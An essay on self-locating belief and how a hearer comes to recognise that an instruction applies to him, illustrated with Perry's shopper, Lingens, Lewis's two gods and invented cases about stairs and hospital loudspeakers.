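# Self-locating belief and acting on instructions addressed to a class or a named recipient

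## What it takes for an instruction to reach the person it is meant for

A self-locating belief is a belief about who one is, where one is or what time it is, which a person expresses with "I", "here" or "now". Philosophers have studied such beliefs closely since the late 1970s, largely because of their connection with action. Following an instruction is a clear example of that connection. Whether an instruction is addressed to one named person or to everyone of a certain kind, the recipient has to recognize that it applies to him.

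Suppose scaffolding blocks the west stair of an office building between floors six and five, so the manager posts a notice in the lobby telling all visitors on floor six to leave by the east stair. A visitor reads the notice, understands it and intends to follow it. As he climbs the stairs to his meeting, he miscounts the landings and thinks he is on floor five when he is on floor six. When the meeting ends, he walks to the west stair.

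### From the notice to the stair

Here is the reasoning that would have taken him the right way:

1. Everyone who is F is to do A.
2. I am F.
3. So I am to do A.

Suppose a visitor on floor six knows that visitors on that floor should leave by the east stair, but doesn't believe that he is one of them. He therefore doesn't conclude that he should leave by the east stair. A hearer's membership belief is his belief that he belongs to the group the instruction addresses.

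Aristotle describes this pattern in *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, where he asks why thought sometimes leads to action and sometimes doesn't. In his example, someone thinks that every man ought to walk and that he is a man himself, and he walks at once. For Aristotle the conclusion is the walking, so long as nothing prevents it. In the scheme above, line three is still only a thought, so someone could reach it and stay in his chair. Aristotle also remarks that people don't stop to consider an obvious premise, such as "I am a man" when the other premise is that walking is good for man. This may be why the second line is so easy to overlook, though someone who can hardly be mistaken about being a man can be mistaken about being a visitor on floor six.

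In *On the Soul (de anima)*, Aristotle gives that line an important role in explaining action. He pairs a universal judgement, that a certain kind of man should do a certain kind of act, with a particular one, that this is such an act and "I a person of the type intended". He first writes that the particular opinion starts the movement, then corrects himself and says that both do, though the universal one stays nearer to rest. The particular judgement contains two premises, one about the agent and one about the thing in front of him. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* separates them with the rule that dry food is good for every man, which a person can apply only if he grasps both that he is a man and that this food is dry. So the visitor could also have gone wrong at the other premise, by knowing that he was on floor six but mistaking the west stair for the east.

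Even when an instruction names its recipient, the recipient must believe that he is the one named. If a notice reads "the holder of pass 47 must leave by the east stair", a visitor needs the belief "I hold pass 47" to conclude that he must leave that way. If the notice gives his name instead, he needs the belief "I am the person with that name". Almost everyone has this belief about their own name, but the reasoning still depends on it. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, makes the same point about explanations of action in general. If a name replaces "I", the explanation works only if we assume that the agent believes he is the person named.

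### "I" and "that man"

The "I" in the second line is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. "I am on floor six" is true when the visitor says it and false when the receptionist in the lobby does.

Identifying the visitor in some other way is not enough if he does not realise that he is the person identified. Suppose a monitor in the corridor shows a camera feed labelled "Floor 6". The visitor sees a man in a grey coat from behind and thinks that the man is on floor six and so should take the east stair. The man is the visitor himself. The visitor now has a true belief de re, a belief about a particular thing or person, which a believer may hold about himself without realising it. This belief does not make him turn round, because he still lacks a belief de se, a belief about himself as himself, which he would put as "I am on floor six".

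The label "de se" comes from Lewis (1979). *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* distinguishes belief de se from other belief de re by how the believer is related to the person the belief is about. Ordinarily, to have a belief de re about someone, one must be acquainted with him, meaning that one's own states depend causally on his in a way suited to carrying reliable information. Watching a man on a screen is one such relation. Being identical with him is another, and a belief held by way of identity is de se. Every belief de se is therefore also a belief de re about oneself, but the visitor at the monitor has a belief de re about himself that is not de se.

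Beliefs of this kind are also called "self-locating". The term is slightly misleading because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), the location need not be a place or a time. It may be one's position among the individuals in the world, so "I am a visitor here, not staff" is as much a self-locating belief as "I am on floor six".

### Other ways for an instruction to fail

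Rules addressed to a class usually leave hearers to work out for themselves that they belong to it. Hart's *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), gives the practical reason in the case of law. No society could support enough officials to tell every member separately about every act required of him, so the standard criminal statute covers a class of people and leaves each of them to notice that it applies to him.

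Hart is wary of describing laws as "addressed" to a class. Addressing people involves getting their attention, or at least trying to, and a law can be complete before anyone affected has heard of it. A gunman who says "Hand over those notes" in an empty room has not ordered anyone to do anything. Hart therefore separates whom a law applies to from who has received it. The phrase "addressed class" is still useful if it means only the people an instruction is for, whether or not it has reached them. A cleaner in the basement who reads the lobby notice is in the audience but outside the addressed class. A visitor who came up to floor six from the garage without passing through the lobby is in the class but has not received the instruction. The man who miscounted the landings is in both the audience and the addressed class.

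The man who miscounted understands the instruction but doesn't know which floor he is on. His problem can look like that of a delivery driver on floor six who knows where he is but not whether the manager counts drivers as visitors, since neither man can supply the second line. The driver can fix his problem by asking the manager what "visitor" means. Asking about the wording wouldn't help the man who miscounted, but a large "6" painted on the wall would.

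Someone may also simply not comply. He knows he is on floor six and knows what that requires, but goes west because his car is on that side. Aristotle describes a condition between this and honest ignorance, in which a man has both premises but uses only the universal one, as someone asleep or drunk has knowledge in one sense but not in another. A visitor who pressed the lift button for six and then walks west, absorbed in conversation, is in something like this condition. It would be odd to say he doesn't know what floor he is on, but he isn't using that knowledge.

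Researchers who study public warnings make a similar distinction. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes a delay between when people receive an alert and when they begin to protect themselves, whatever the hazard and whoever sent the warning. During this delay, people are understanding the warning, believing it, personalizing it, deciding what to do, and looking for confirmation. Personalizing is the closest of these to acquiring a membership belief, and it is listed separately from understanding and believing. A woman can understand and believe a flood warning but think it applies to another street.

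### Believing, acting and being obliged

We can ask whether the visitor believes he belongs to the addressed class, whether he will take the east stair, and whether he ought to. These questions are easy to confuse because in ordinary life they usually have the same answer.

They come apart quickly. The man who goes west to reach his car believes that he belongs and does not act. A visitor who thinks he is on floor five may go east simply because the crowd is going that way, in which case he does what the manager wanted without believing that he belongs. (Whether someone could act on an instruction, and not merely in line with it, while lacking the membership belief is a matter of dispute.)

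"Ought" is harder, because it depends on what we judge the action against. Given that he is on floor six, and given where the scaffolding is, the visitor who miscounted ought to go east. But walking west may have been perfectly sensible given the information he had. Someone might reply, in the spirit of Hart's remark about what rules require of people, that he ought to have checked the floor number before setting off. That criticism of his enquiries could be fair even if his choice of stair was reasonable given what he believed.

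### Being unsure whether one belongs

So far the visitor has been wrong about his floor, but often a person is only unsure. A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, so a visitor with credence 0.25 that he is on floor six gives it one chance in four. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Let minutes lost be the only thing that matters. The east stair takes 4 minutes from either floor. The west stair takes 1 minute from floor five, but from floor six it leads to the scaffolding and a walk back, 10 minutes in all. If the visitor's credence that he is on floor six is p, then:

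- expected minutes by the west stair = 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p
- expected minutes by the east stair = 4

The two stairs take equally long on average when p is one third. At a credence of 0.25, the west stair takes 3.25 minutes on average and is the better choice. At 0.4 it takes 4.6 minutes, so a visitor who thinks he is probably on floor five should still go east. He doesn't need to believe outright that he belongs to the class. This calculation leaves out any reason he has to follow the manager's rule beyond the minutes it saves.

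The man's credence is usually taken to be spread over possible worlds, which are complete ways for things to be. This works for the story as told, since he is on floor five in one world and on floor six in another. But suppose there are two visitors in matching grey coats at matching desks, one on each floor, and each knows all this but can't tell which of the two he is. Both know what the building is like and who is in it, but neither knows which occupant he is, and a list of possible worlds has no place to record that.

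A centred world is a possible world together with a marked time and individual, often written as a triple ⟨w, t, i⟩. "This world, noon, the visitor on floor five" and "this world, noon, the visitor on floor six" are different centred worlds built on the same possible world, and each visitor can give each of them a credence of 0.5. The belief "I am on floor six" corresponds to the set of all triples in which i is on floor six at t in w. Lewis, who found the device in Quine, argued that decision theory changes very little if we replace possible worlds with centred worlds. Probabilities and values attach to centred worlds just as they did to possible worlds, so the calculation about the stairs stays the same.

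The story of the matching desks is contrived. Most people can describe themselves in some way that they know fits nobody else, and they could then work out where they are from an ordinary fact ("the man who has just dropped his pen is on floor six"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason examples of pure ignorance about oneself get so strange. Defenders of self-locating belief reply that the fact about the pen helps only a man who already believes that he himself dropped it.

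### The simple view of belief

Both sides of that exchange have in mind the simple view that belief is a relation between a person and a proposition, and that a proposition is true or false for everyone alike. On this view, two people in the same world who believe the same proposition are either both right or both wrong.

Versions of the simple view differ in how finely they divide propositions. Lewis, who held the view until shortly before he attacked it, took propositions to be sets of possible worlds. The version Perry sets out, which he calls "the doctrine of propositions", divides them more finely because it counts two propositions as the same only if they also involve the same concepts. On that version, "the man in the grey coat is on floor six" and "the man on the monitor is on floor six" are different things to believe even when there is just one man, since a person might accept one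 and doubt the other. Not everybody accepted a version of the simple view, but it had real attractions. Beliefs and desires work together to produce behaviour, and Lewis observes that this is much easier to describe if their objects are all of one kind and stand in logical relations to one another.

The doubts about it go back at least to Gottlob Frege, who wrote in 1918 that everyone is presented to himself "in a special and primitive way" (quoted by Skiba in *Frege's Unthinkable Thoughts*). Hector-Neri Castañeda took up the subject in a series of papers beginning in 1966. He called "I" and "now" "essential indexicals", as Perry recalls in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). In the late 1970s, Perry and Lewis turned these observations into a general problem for theories of belief.

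The simple view can account for the first line of the visitor's reasoning, that all visitors on floor six are to leave by the east stair. The manager, the receptionist and the visitor can all believe this, and they will be right or wrong together. But the visitor would be right to think "I am on floor six" and the receptionist would be wrong, though they are in the same building on the same afternoon. Perry and Lewis both concluded that no ordinary proposition captures what the visitor thinks in using "I". Both revised the simple view, Perry in its account of what it is to believe something and Lewis in its account of what we believe.

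## The shopper and the amnesiac who do not know they are being described

Perry's best-known case against the simple view is set in a supermarket. He followed a trail of sugar on the floor up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper whose sack had torn. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but he never caught up with anyone. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, so he stopped and straightened the sack.

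The shopper had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He had not believed "I am making a mess", because he did not know that he was that shopper. Now suppose that a clerk has put up a card at the end of the aisle that reads "The shopper with the torn sack should stop." He reads it on his third lap and agrees with it, but he doesn't stop, because he doesn't realize that it is about him. Instead he speeds up, so that he can find the man and tell him to stop.

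### What would stop the shopper

The shopper seems to lack a fact about the man he is chasing. If we tell him that John Perry is the shopper with the torn sack, he will probably stop, but only because he believes that he is John Perry. Perry illustrates this by supposing that he had believed he was Charles de Gaulle. He would then have stopped on hearing that de Gaulle was making a mess, but not on hearing that John Perry was.

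The "I" in the shopper's belief "I am making a mess" is not short for a description either. Suppose he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, and learns that this philosopher is making the mess. He stops if he believes that he fits the description. But he could be wrong about that, since he may have forgotten that he shaved and went to the A & P instead. His belief that the bearded philosopher in Safeway is making a mess would then be false, but his belief "I am making a mess" would still be true.

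Even if the shopper saw the man making the mess, he might not realize that he was that man. With mirrors at both ends of the counter, he could mistake his own reflection for someone in the next aisle and say truly, "He is making a mess." He would then have a belief de re about himself, like the visitor watching himself on the corridor monitor, but Perry says that he would have sped up his pursuit.

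He will stop if he sees the torn sack in the cart in front of him and believes the cart is his. In *Modeling De Se Belief*, Molyneux and Teller describe a version in which the shopper leaves his cart to search on foot, comes across it again without recognising it, and fixes the leaking bag. The sugar stops leaking, but he still thinks somebody else was spilling it. He can follow the instruction "Fix the leaking bag" without knowing whose bag it is. But if he is told "The shopper with the torn sack should stop", he may well go on looking for the man it is meant for.

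In a companion case, he works for the lottery, sending out the winnings. He learns that a Mr Perry has won, doesn't realise that he is Mr Perry, and posts the money to the winner's address. He has done what his employer wanted, and to do it he only had to know that he was the clerk. If winners had been required to collect their money in person, he wouldn't have gone, because he didn't know that he was the winner.

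### Lingens and the war hero

In *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), Perry imagines an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He won't know who or where he is, however much he learns from them, until he is ready to say that this place is aisle five, floor six, and that he is Rudolf Lingens.

Suppose the amnesiac also finds a notice pinned to a shelf: "Rudolf Lingens should report to the desk." He does not know that he is Lingens, so he hopes somebody will tell Lingens.

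| What he learns | Does he go to the desk? |
|---|---|
| Lingens's date of birth, career and friends | No |
| The desk is on the ground floor | No, though he now knows where Lingens should go |
| Lingens is in aisle five, floor six | Only if he knows that he is in that aisle himself, with nobody else there |
| Lingens is reading a copy of the biography with a coffee stain on page 40 | Yes, if he sees the stain on his own page and believes that no other reader has such a copy |
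| "You are Lingens", from a friend | Yes, if he believes the friend and realises that the friend is talking to him |

The stain helps Lingens in a way that another fifty pages of biography could not, because he can connect it with something he already believes about himself, that he is looking at a stained page.

Hector-Neri Castañeda had described a similar amnesiac in the 1960s, a war hero whom he called Quintus. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, tells the story with a soldier named Elwood Fritchey. Fritchey performs heroic deeds in a battle, suffers an injury that cuts him off from his memories, loses his dog tags and ends up in a military hospital. Nobody there can identify him, partly because the army's records wrongly list his eyes as brown. The staff hand him a list of all the soldiers in the battle with a few key facts about each, and he can't say which one he is.

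Then a nurse comes in with a tray, and he says, "Good, I am hungry." He knows who is hungry, whose mouth the food has to go into, and whose arms will move when he decides to eat. Perry calls this primitive self-knowledge. It covers what a person learns about himself in ways that normally inform him only about himself, such as feeling hunger, and his knowledge of how to perform acts that normally affect himself, such as scratching his own back.

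An amnesiac can therefore still follow some instructions. If Elwood Fritchey has forgotten his name, he will stay in bed after reading "Elwood Fritchey should report to the ward office", however carefully he reads it, but if he is hungry, he will respond at once to "Anyone who is hungry should sit up".

Perry concludes that knowing who one is means knowing which member one is of some set of people one can identify. Fritchey can tell which of the two people in his room he is, but not which of the names on the list is his. Perry could not find himself on a list of retired Stanford professors that gave only their university ID numbers.

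Fritchey, the amnesiac, also shows that "I" doesn't need a good description behind it. As García-Carpintero observes in *Token-Reflexive Presuppositions and the De Se*, such a man can think about himself in a fully first-personal way while knowing very little about himself. The shopper's case showed that even having plenty of descriptions of oneself isn't enough.

### The argument from ignorance

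The shopper and Lingens might both be missing some ordinary fact, since neither knows everything. Lewis removes that possibility with an example of two gods who live in one world and know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that each may see every part of the world equally well, and so be unable to tell where he is looking from.

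The argument is short:

1. Each god knows every proposition that is true at his world.
2. Each god is ignorant of something, namely which god he is.
3. So there is something to know besides propositions.

Imagine a decree that the god on the tallest mountain is to rest. Both gods know the decree, which mountain is the tallest, and what the god who lives there throws. But neither can tell whether he is the one who should rest, and he has no more facts to look up.

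Some philosophers, called haecceitists, would deny that the gods know every proposition. They hold that two worlds can be exactly alike in every quality and still differ in which individual is where. Call the gods' world W, and let V be a world just like it except that the two gods have swapped places. A haecceitist could say that a god who doesn't know which mountain he is on doesn't know whether his world is W or V, and so lacks a proposition.

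Lewis replies by supposing that the god knows his world is W. W still has two mountains, and for all the god knows, he could live on either. A haecceitist might insist that the god must now know the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain". Lewis agrees that he does. But which proposition the sentence expresses depends on which god he is, so he doesn't know that this proposition is the one he would be expressing.

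### The argument from difference

The other argument doesn't require anyone to be ignorant. Perry's example has two hikers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names John and David. A bear is about to attack John, and both hikers believe this. John rolls up in a ball and keeps still, while David runs for help.

1. John and David differ in what they believe, in a way that explains why they act differently.
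2. They believe all the same relevant propositions.
3. So some differences in belief are not differences in which propositions people believe.

Suppose both hikers have read the same leaflet: "If a bear attacks you, curl up. If it attacks your companion, fetch help." Both know that if a bear attacks John, the leaflet requires John to curl up and David to fetch help. They correctly follow the same instructions by doing different things.

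Perry also considers the reverse case, in which the hikers believe different propositions but behave the same way. If a bear were about to attack each of them, both would curl up. John would believe that a bear was about to attack John, and David that a bear was about to attack David. To predict what the hikers will do, it helps more to know that each is thinking "A bear is about to attack me" than to know which hiker his belief is about.

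The argument's opening premise deserves the most scrutiny. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attribute the difference to what each man can do, not to what he believes.

### Why ignorance needs stranger cases

An argument that relies on a person's ignorance works only if no ordinary fact would remove that ignorance. An ordinary fact could easily remove Lingens's, as it could for the man who dropped his pen. If Lingens thinks of himself as the only man in a plaid shirt reading that biography, a report of where that man is will tell him where he is. To keep him ignorant, we must put another man in a plaid shirt somewhere else with another copy, and ensure that every other description he believes is unique to him also fits someone else. We end up with examples involving pairs of amnesiacs with identical experiences, universes with two matching halves, or gods.

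Defenders can reply, as they did about the pen, that the report helps Lingens only if he already believes he is that man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this reply has some merit but says it weakens the argument. The example was meant to convince people who didn't already believe in a special kind of self-locating belief. A defender who has to explain why the description doesn't count relies on the theory the example was supposed to support.

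The hikers cause no such trouble. We can give both of them as many descriptions of themselves as we like, because nothing in the argument depends on their lacking one. They only need to agree on the facts that matter, and people standing next to each other often do. The same is true of Perry's two lost campers, who trust the same guidebook and would mark all the same sentences in it true, but disagree about which lake is in front of them. (His professor, who knows that a meeting starts at noon but not that it is noon now, raises the problem about time.)

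Differences in desire work the same way. Suppose one hiker wants to lead and the other wants to follow. They favour the same outcome, with the same man in front, but want different things for themselves. For these reasons the argument from difference is the better foundation. The example of the gods is still useful because it shows that the problem would remain even if people knew more.

### Perry's theory: the same proposition in a new state

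Perry still holds that we believe ordinary propositions, but he adds that a person believes a proposition by being in a belief state. People in the same state can believe different propositions, and one person can believe the same proposition by being in different states.

We can label a belief state with the sentence that a sincere person in it would be ready to use. If a person x is in the state labeled "I should report to the desk" at time t, then x believes of x that he should report to the desk at t. The state thus fixes a rule, the same for everyone, that assigns a proposition to each person and time. In this state, Lingens believes that Lingens should report to the desk, and another reader, Ellen, believes that Ellen should.

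On this theory, Lingens learns from the notice that Lingens should report to the desk. He believes this about Lingens, who is in fact himself, by being in the state that goes with "Lingens should report to the desk". Almost anyone in the library could be in that state without getting up. Then he works out who he is and enters the state that goes with "I should report to the desk". He already believed the proposition, but now he believes it in a new way, and people in this new state go to the desk if they want to do as they should.

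Perry makes the same point about all the good-hearted people who have ever seen sugar on a supermarket floor and been ready to say "I am making a mess". We expect each of them to look in his own cart. They share a belief state but no relevant proposition, since each has a belief about a different person.

Another way to keep propositions was to say that only one thinker can grasp some of them. Frege seems to have thought this about "I". Lingens would then discover a proposition that nobody else could grasp. Perry admits that he has no conclusive argument against such private propositions, but he believes in one common world and sees no need to give it up. His own theory leaves only a harmless kind of privacy. Other shoppers can share his belief that John Perry is spilling the sugar, and they can also be in the state that goes with "I am making a mess". But only John Perry can have the belief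 about John Perry by being in that state.

Perry must then explain what belief states are and why they matter to action. He classified them by the sentences that go with them, which is convenient but doesn't explain what about a state gets someone out of his chair. García-Carpintero presses this point. He thinks that talk of useful ways to classify states can make their significance seem to depend on our purposes, when it should come from the states themselves.

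### Lewis's theory: believing is ascribing a property to oneself

Lewis instead changes the account of what we believe. On his theory, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and a property is the set of all possible individuals that have it. When John thinks a bear is about to attack him, he ascribes to himself the property of being about to be attacked by a bear, but David does not ascribe that property to himself.

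Ordinary beliefs are a special case. Someone who believes that snow is white ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where snow is white. Everybody in such a world has this property, and nobody in any other world does. Exactly one property of this kind corresponds to each ordinary proposition, so the switch from propositions to properties loses nothing. But some properties, like being on floor six, belong to only some of the people in a world, and no ordinary proposition corresponds to them. Lewis can say that the object of John's belief is one of these properties.

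Centred worlds make the theory easy to run on Lingens. Suppose that his reading has told him everything about his world, w, and that three people in it might, for all he knows, be him. His beliefs then leave open three centred worlds:

- ⟨w, noon, Lingens⟩
- ⟨w, noon, a man in aisle two⟩
- ⟨w, noon, a man in the basement⟩

More facts about w won't rule out any of the three centres, because every fact about w holds at all of them. The notice "Lingens should report to the desk" won't rule any out either, because if it is true in w, it is true at every centre in w.

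Suppose he now looks up and sees a red chair in front of him. He ascribes to himself the property of facing a red chair. He also knows from his books that Lingens is the only person in w facing a red chair at noon, so he can rule out the other two centred worlds. The person at the centre of the remaining one should report to the desk, so Lingens ascribes that property to himself and goes.

On Lewis's account, Lingens needed more than the facts in the books to reach a self-locating belief. He already had one about what he could see, and the facts helped him get from that belief to another. Lewis compares an encyclopedia to a pocket map without a dot marking the reader's position. Everything on the map is correct, but the reader can't tell from the map alone where he is standing.

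Lewis treats desire in the same way. Lingens wants to find his way out. In some of the worlds he can't rule out, one lost reader escapes and another doesn't, and he might be either one. He wants to be the one who escapes, which is different from simply liking or disliking such a world.

### Choosing between them

Perry and Lewis agree about how Lingens will behave, but they describe his discovery differently. Perry says that Lingens comes to believe a proposition he already believed, but in a new state, while Lewis says that he acquires a belief with a new object. They disagree in the same way about Heimson, Perry's slightly mad character who thinks he is David Hume. Heimson and Hume both think "I wrote the *Treatise*", but only Hume is right. Perry says that they are in the same state and believe different propositions. Lewis says that they believe the same thing, since each ascribes to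 himself the property of having written the *Treatise*, which only Hume has.

Part of this disagreement is about what an object of belief is for. Lewis wants it to describe what is in the believer's head, so that it can help explain what the believer does. If Heimson's head could match Hume's in every relevant way, Lewis thinks the two men should count as believing alike. Perry explains action by the belief state, so he can let the proposition depend partly on who the believer is. Both also need to explain how one person passes a self-locating belief to another in speech, since a hearer who copied the speaker's "I" would form the wrong belief.

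Molyneux and Teller complain that Lewis leaves his central notion, self-ascription, unexplained. Suppose a man sees someone's reflection in a window and notices that the trousers are on fire, but doesn't realise they are his own. Lewis can distinguish the man's belief from the belief that his own trousers are on fire, because the man ascribes to himself the property of watching someone whose trousers are on fire, not the property of wearing burning trousers. But we are told only that ascribing a property to oneself is believing that one has it oneself, which is what we wanted to understand.

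I think that complaint is right, but it identifies a missing explanation rather than a counterexample. Lewis clearly describes which possibilities Lingens has left open, which is all we need for a calculation like the one about the two stairs. Perry's theory is a more natural place to start if we want to know what happens inside Lingens when he gets up.

### Stalnaker's alternative

Robert Stalnaker tried to explain self-locating belief using only ordinary propositions. Schwarz, in *Stalnaker on self-location II*, illustrates the idea with a version of Lingens who thinks he is Gustav Lauben. When this Lingens says "I am sad", the worlds that fit his beliefs are worlds in which Lauben produces that very utterance. His mistake about himself is therefore also a mistake about the world, because he is wrong about who is speaking. When he learns that he is Lingens, he rules those worlds out. The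 same explanation works for a silent thought, since he can wonder who is having this particular thought.

But someone can believe such a proposition without applying it to himself. García-Carpintero describes an objection from Perry in which a helpful shopper, standing behind the messy one, calls out, "You are making a mess." The messy shopper accepts that whoever "you" refers to is making a mess, but he doesn't realise that it refers to him, so he walks on. Stalnaker answered that the messy shopper's beliefs as a whole would still differ from those of a shopper who did realise. That may be true in the shopper's case, but it doesn't help with the two gods, who agree about every ordinary proposition.

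Stalnaker's later work also uses centred worlds, but there the centre only links a believer to the worlds that fit their beliefs and adds nothing to their information. Schwarz asks how this could explain action. Two friends want to meet, and both know that one of them must turn left and the other right. They have the same ordinary beliefs and the same desires, yet each turns a different way. If the links explain this difference, choices no longer depend only on beliefs and desires, and standard decision theory needs revising. On Lewis's theory, the friends act differently because they have different beliefs.

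### Is this just the old puzzle about names?

Several philosophers think that all these cases arise from a more familiar puzzle. Frege asked how someone could believe that Hesperus, seen in the evening, is a planet but deny that Phosphorus, seen in the morning, is one, when both are Venus. The thinker isn't irrational, because he doesn't know that his two ways of thinking are about the same thing. Perhaps the shopper is in the same position, with "I" and "the shopper with the torn sack" as his two ways of thinking about himself.

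Ruth Millikan, Ofra Magidor, and Cappelen and Dever have all argued along these lines. Cappelen and Dever rewrite the supermarket story so that the shopper is looking for Clark Kent, who is making a mess. He keeps passing Superman without stopping because he doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent. When he finds out, he tells Superman to clean up. Magidor does the same with the library story. In her version, Lingens could read a book containing every truth about Hesperus and still not know whether Phosphorus is a planet.

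Instructions do go wrong in this way. Someone ordered to send a missile to Hesperus, who knows only how to send one to Phosphorus, will do nothing until he learns that they are the same planet. *Islands of Perspectival Thought* (Morgan 2023) uses a case like this to introduce the dispute. A visitor told to leave by the east stair might be standing beside it without knowing that it is the east stair. If the shopper's mistake is of the same sort, beliefs about oneself seem to pose no special problem.

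Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that the two puzzles are distinct. One of their reasons is that anyone can share the discovery in the Superman story. When the shopper learns that Superman is Clark Kent, another shopper, Susan, can learn exactly the same thing. If Susan watches the shopper push his cart in Perry's original story, both of them can think "That shopper is making a mess", he because he sees himself in a mirror. But when he realises that he is the shopper, there seems to be nothing Susan could learn that would be the same discovery. She can't learn "I am making a mess", which is false of her. "You are making a mess" isn't the same discovery either, because she may have believed it before he realised anything, and so may he, if he had been shouting at the mirror.

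Their other main reason concerns how the ignorance ends. A thinker who doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus can work it out from impersonal facts, such as that one planet is visible at both times of day. But suppose two people, one born in Vienna and the other not, have no idea who they are and are told all the impersonal facts about the world. Since they start from the same position and receive the same information, it would be very odd if one of them could rationally conclude "I was born in Vienna" and the other "I was not".

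Torre and Weber acknowledge that this contrast isn't quite as clean as it looks. People often think of a planet as the one they can see over there, and that description is already self-locating. Many ordinary puzzles about names therefore can't be settled by impersonal facts either. This doesn't help the sceptics much, because the cases they hoped would explain self-locating belief away already involve it. Still, not every puzzle about names is a puzzle about oneself. We could introduce one name for whoever proved the completeness of first-order logic and another for whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. A person might not know that both names refer to Kurt Gödel, and that ignorance would have nothing to do with the person's own position in the world.

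The reply I find most convincing uses the two gods. Suppose each finds out which god he is. Neither is then ignorant of anything, including any identity. They still agree about every ordinary proposition, yet one thinks "I am on the tallest mountain" and the other thinks "I am on the coldest mountain", and only one of them will apply the decree about resting to himself. Even if a sceptic refuses to call this a puzzle case, the simple view cannot describe the difference in belief.

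Like the informed gods, the hikers John and David haven't mistaken anyone for anyone else. So the comparison with Superman fits the shopper and Lingens fairly well but doesn't fit the bear attack at all. It also threatens Perry less than Lewis, because, as García-Carpintero points out, Perry already draws the same general lesson from "I" and "Superman", that we have to look at how a person believes something as well as what he believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a good solution to Frege's puzzle might spare us from changing our theory of propositions the way Lewis does. But we would still have to recognise the first-person way of believing as distinct.

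### When a name does the work of "I"

A person doesn't need the word "I" to have self-locating beliefs. When Tarzan says "Tarzan hungry!", he is telling us that he himself is hungry. Molyneux and Teller pair him with Eloise, a child in one of Perry's examples who refers to herself by name. Tarzan's name hasn't become an indexical, because he also takes it to refer to him when other people use it. Millikan goes further and imagines creatures who each have a special name that they use in all their self-locating thoughts and nowhere else. These creatures could lack indexicals and still think about themselves as themselves.

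The word "I" can also appear in a report of someone's attitude when the person didn't realize the attitude was about himself. Molyneux and Teller imagine Castañeda with amnesia, reading a newspaper story about a missing philosopher and hoping that the man will return to his life of philosophy. After regaining his memory, he can truly report, "I hoped, not realizing that it was myself, that I would return." The last "I" refers to him, though at the time he thought he was hoping for a stranger's return.

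In 1979, Perry wrote that replacing "I" with another term destroys the explanation of what he did in the supermarket. He later said that what matters is the function the first person performs. In *On Knowing Who I Am*, he denies ever having meant that our brains are full of mental indexicals. A newborn sucks when it sees a nipple in front of it, and nobody supposes that it first thinks a sentence containing "I".

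On this later account, a person keeps what he learns by feeling and looking in something like a mental file, which his actions draw on. Tarzan's file has his name attached. If a notice on a tree reads "Tarzan should report to the river", he can go straight there without needing to think "I am Tarzan". Lingens knows the name "Lingens" just as well, but he keeps everything he reads under that name in a separate file, as he would for a stranger.

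A person can stop recognizing his own name as his. Perry supposes that before the battle, Elwood Fritchey might have looked at the barracks bulletin board each morning to see whether he had kitchen duty. If he was hungry and saw his name on the list, he would know both facts about himself and could act on them together. In the hospital with amnesia, he could read the same list and remember every word without knowing that he was the one with kitchen duty.

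## A loudspeaker announcement heard by many people

A loudspeaker announcement reaches a whole room at once, whereas Elwood Fritchey could read the kitchen duty list alone and at his own pace. Most of the people who hear an announcement may not be the ones it is for. *Perry on Self-Knowledge* (Van Leeuwen, 2012) opens with a case of this kind. The public address system at an airport calls "John Perry to the counter at Gate 27A", and a man who has been watching the planes walks to the counter and says that he is John Perry.

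In Van Leeuwen's next version, the man has amnesia and stays in his seat. It doesn't help to tell him that John Perry is a philosopher with a white beard sitting near Gate 27A, since he doesn't realise that he is that philosopher either.

So far the case is like that of Lingens, but set in an airport. Van Leeuwen also explains how the man finds out who he is. The man gets information through two channels, one agent-relative and the other objective. When he sees the sign for Gate 27A or feels the seat underneath him, he learns something about where he is through the agent-relative channel, whether or not he is thinking about himself. Through the objective channel he learns facts, such as that John Perry is a philosopher or that interest rates have risen in Singapore, which have no connection with him until he makes one.

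The man touches his chin and finds a beard. He sees in the window that the beard is white, which helps only because he realises that the reflection is his. He notices that he has been having deep thoughts about language. He has also learned from a book in the bag next to him that John Perry is a white-bearded philosopher of language. Eventually, what he has noticed about himself matches what he has learned about Perry too closely to be a coincidence, and he exclaims that he is John Perry.

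An inference from coincidence can be weak or strong. If a conference on the philosophy of language had just ended nearby, there might be four white-bearded philosophers at the gate, and the man would have reason to think only that he might be the intended recipient.

### Three patients and four wordings

The airport story follows a single hearer, so here is an invented case for comparing several. Three amnesiac patients lie in identical beds on a hospital ward, each with a glass of water within reach. Patient A is about to have an operation and needs an empty stomach. Patients B and C may drink as they please. All three know this, but none knows which patient he is. From an office on another floor, a doctor says over the loudspeaker, "Patient A must not drink."

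The doctor could have put the instruction in other ways, and each wording requires a hearer to believe something different about himself.

| Wording | What a hearer must believe to apply it to himself | What could tell him |
|---|---|---|
| "Patient A must not drink" | "I am Patient A" | A wristband with his letter on it |
| "Whoever is in bed two must not drink" | "I am in bed two" | A number on the bed frame |
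| "You must not drink" | "I am the person the doctor is talking to" | A look or a touch, if the doctor were in the room |
| "Everyone must leave the water alone" | "I am one of the people the doctor means" | Knowing that he is a patient on this ward |

A name is little use to patients who have forgotten theirs, so the doctor should use a description that each patient can check from his bed. "Whoever has a scar on his left knee" would work well if only Patient A had one, since each man could look under his blanket. "Whoever arrived on the ward first" would be no better than the name, because the patients couldn't tell whether it applied to them.

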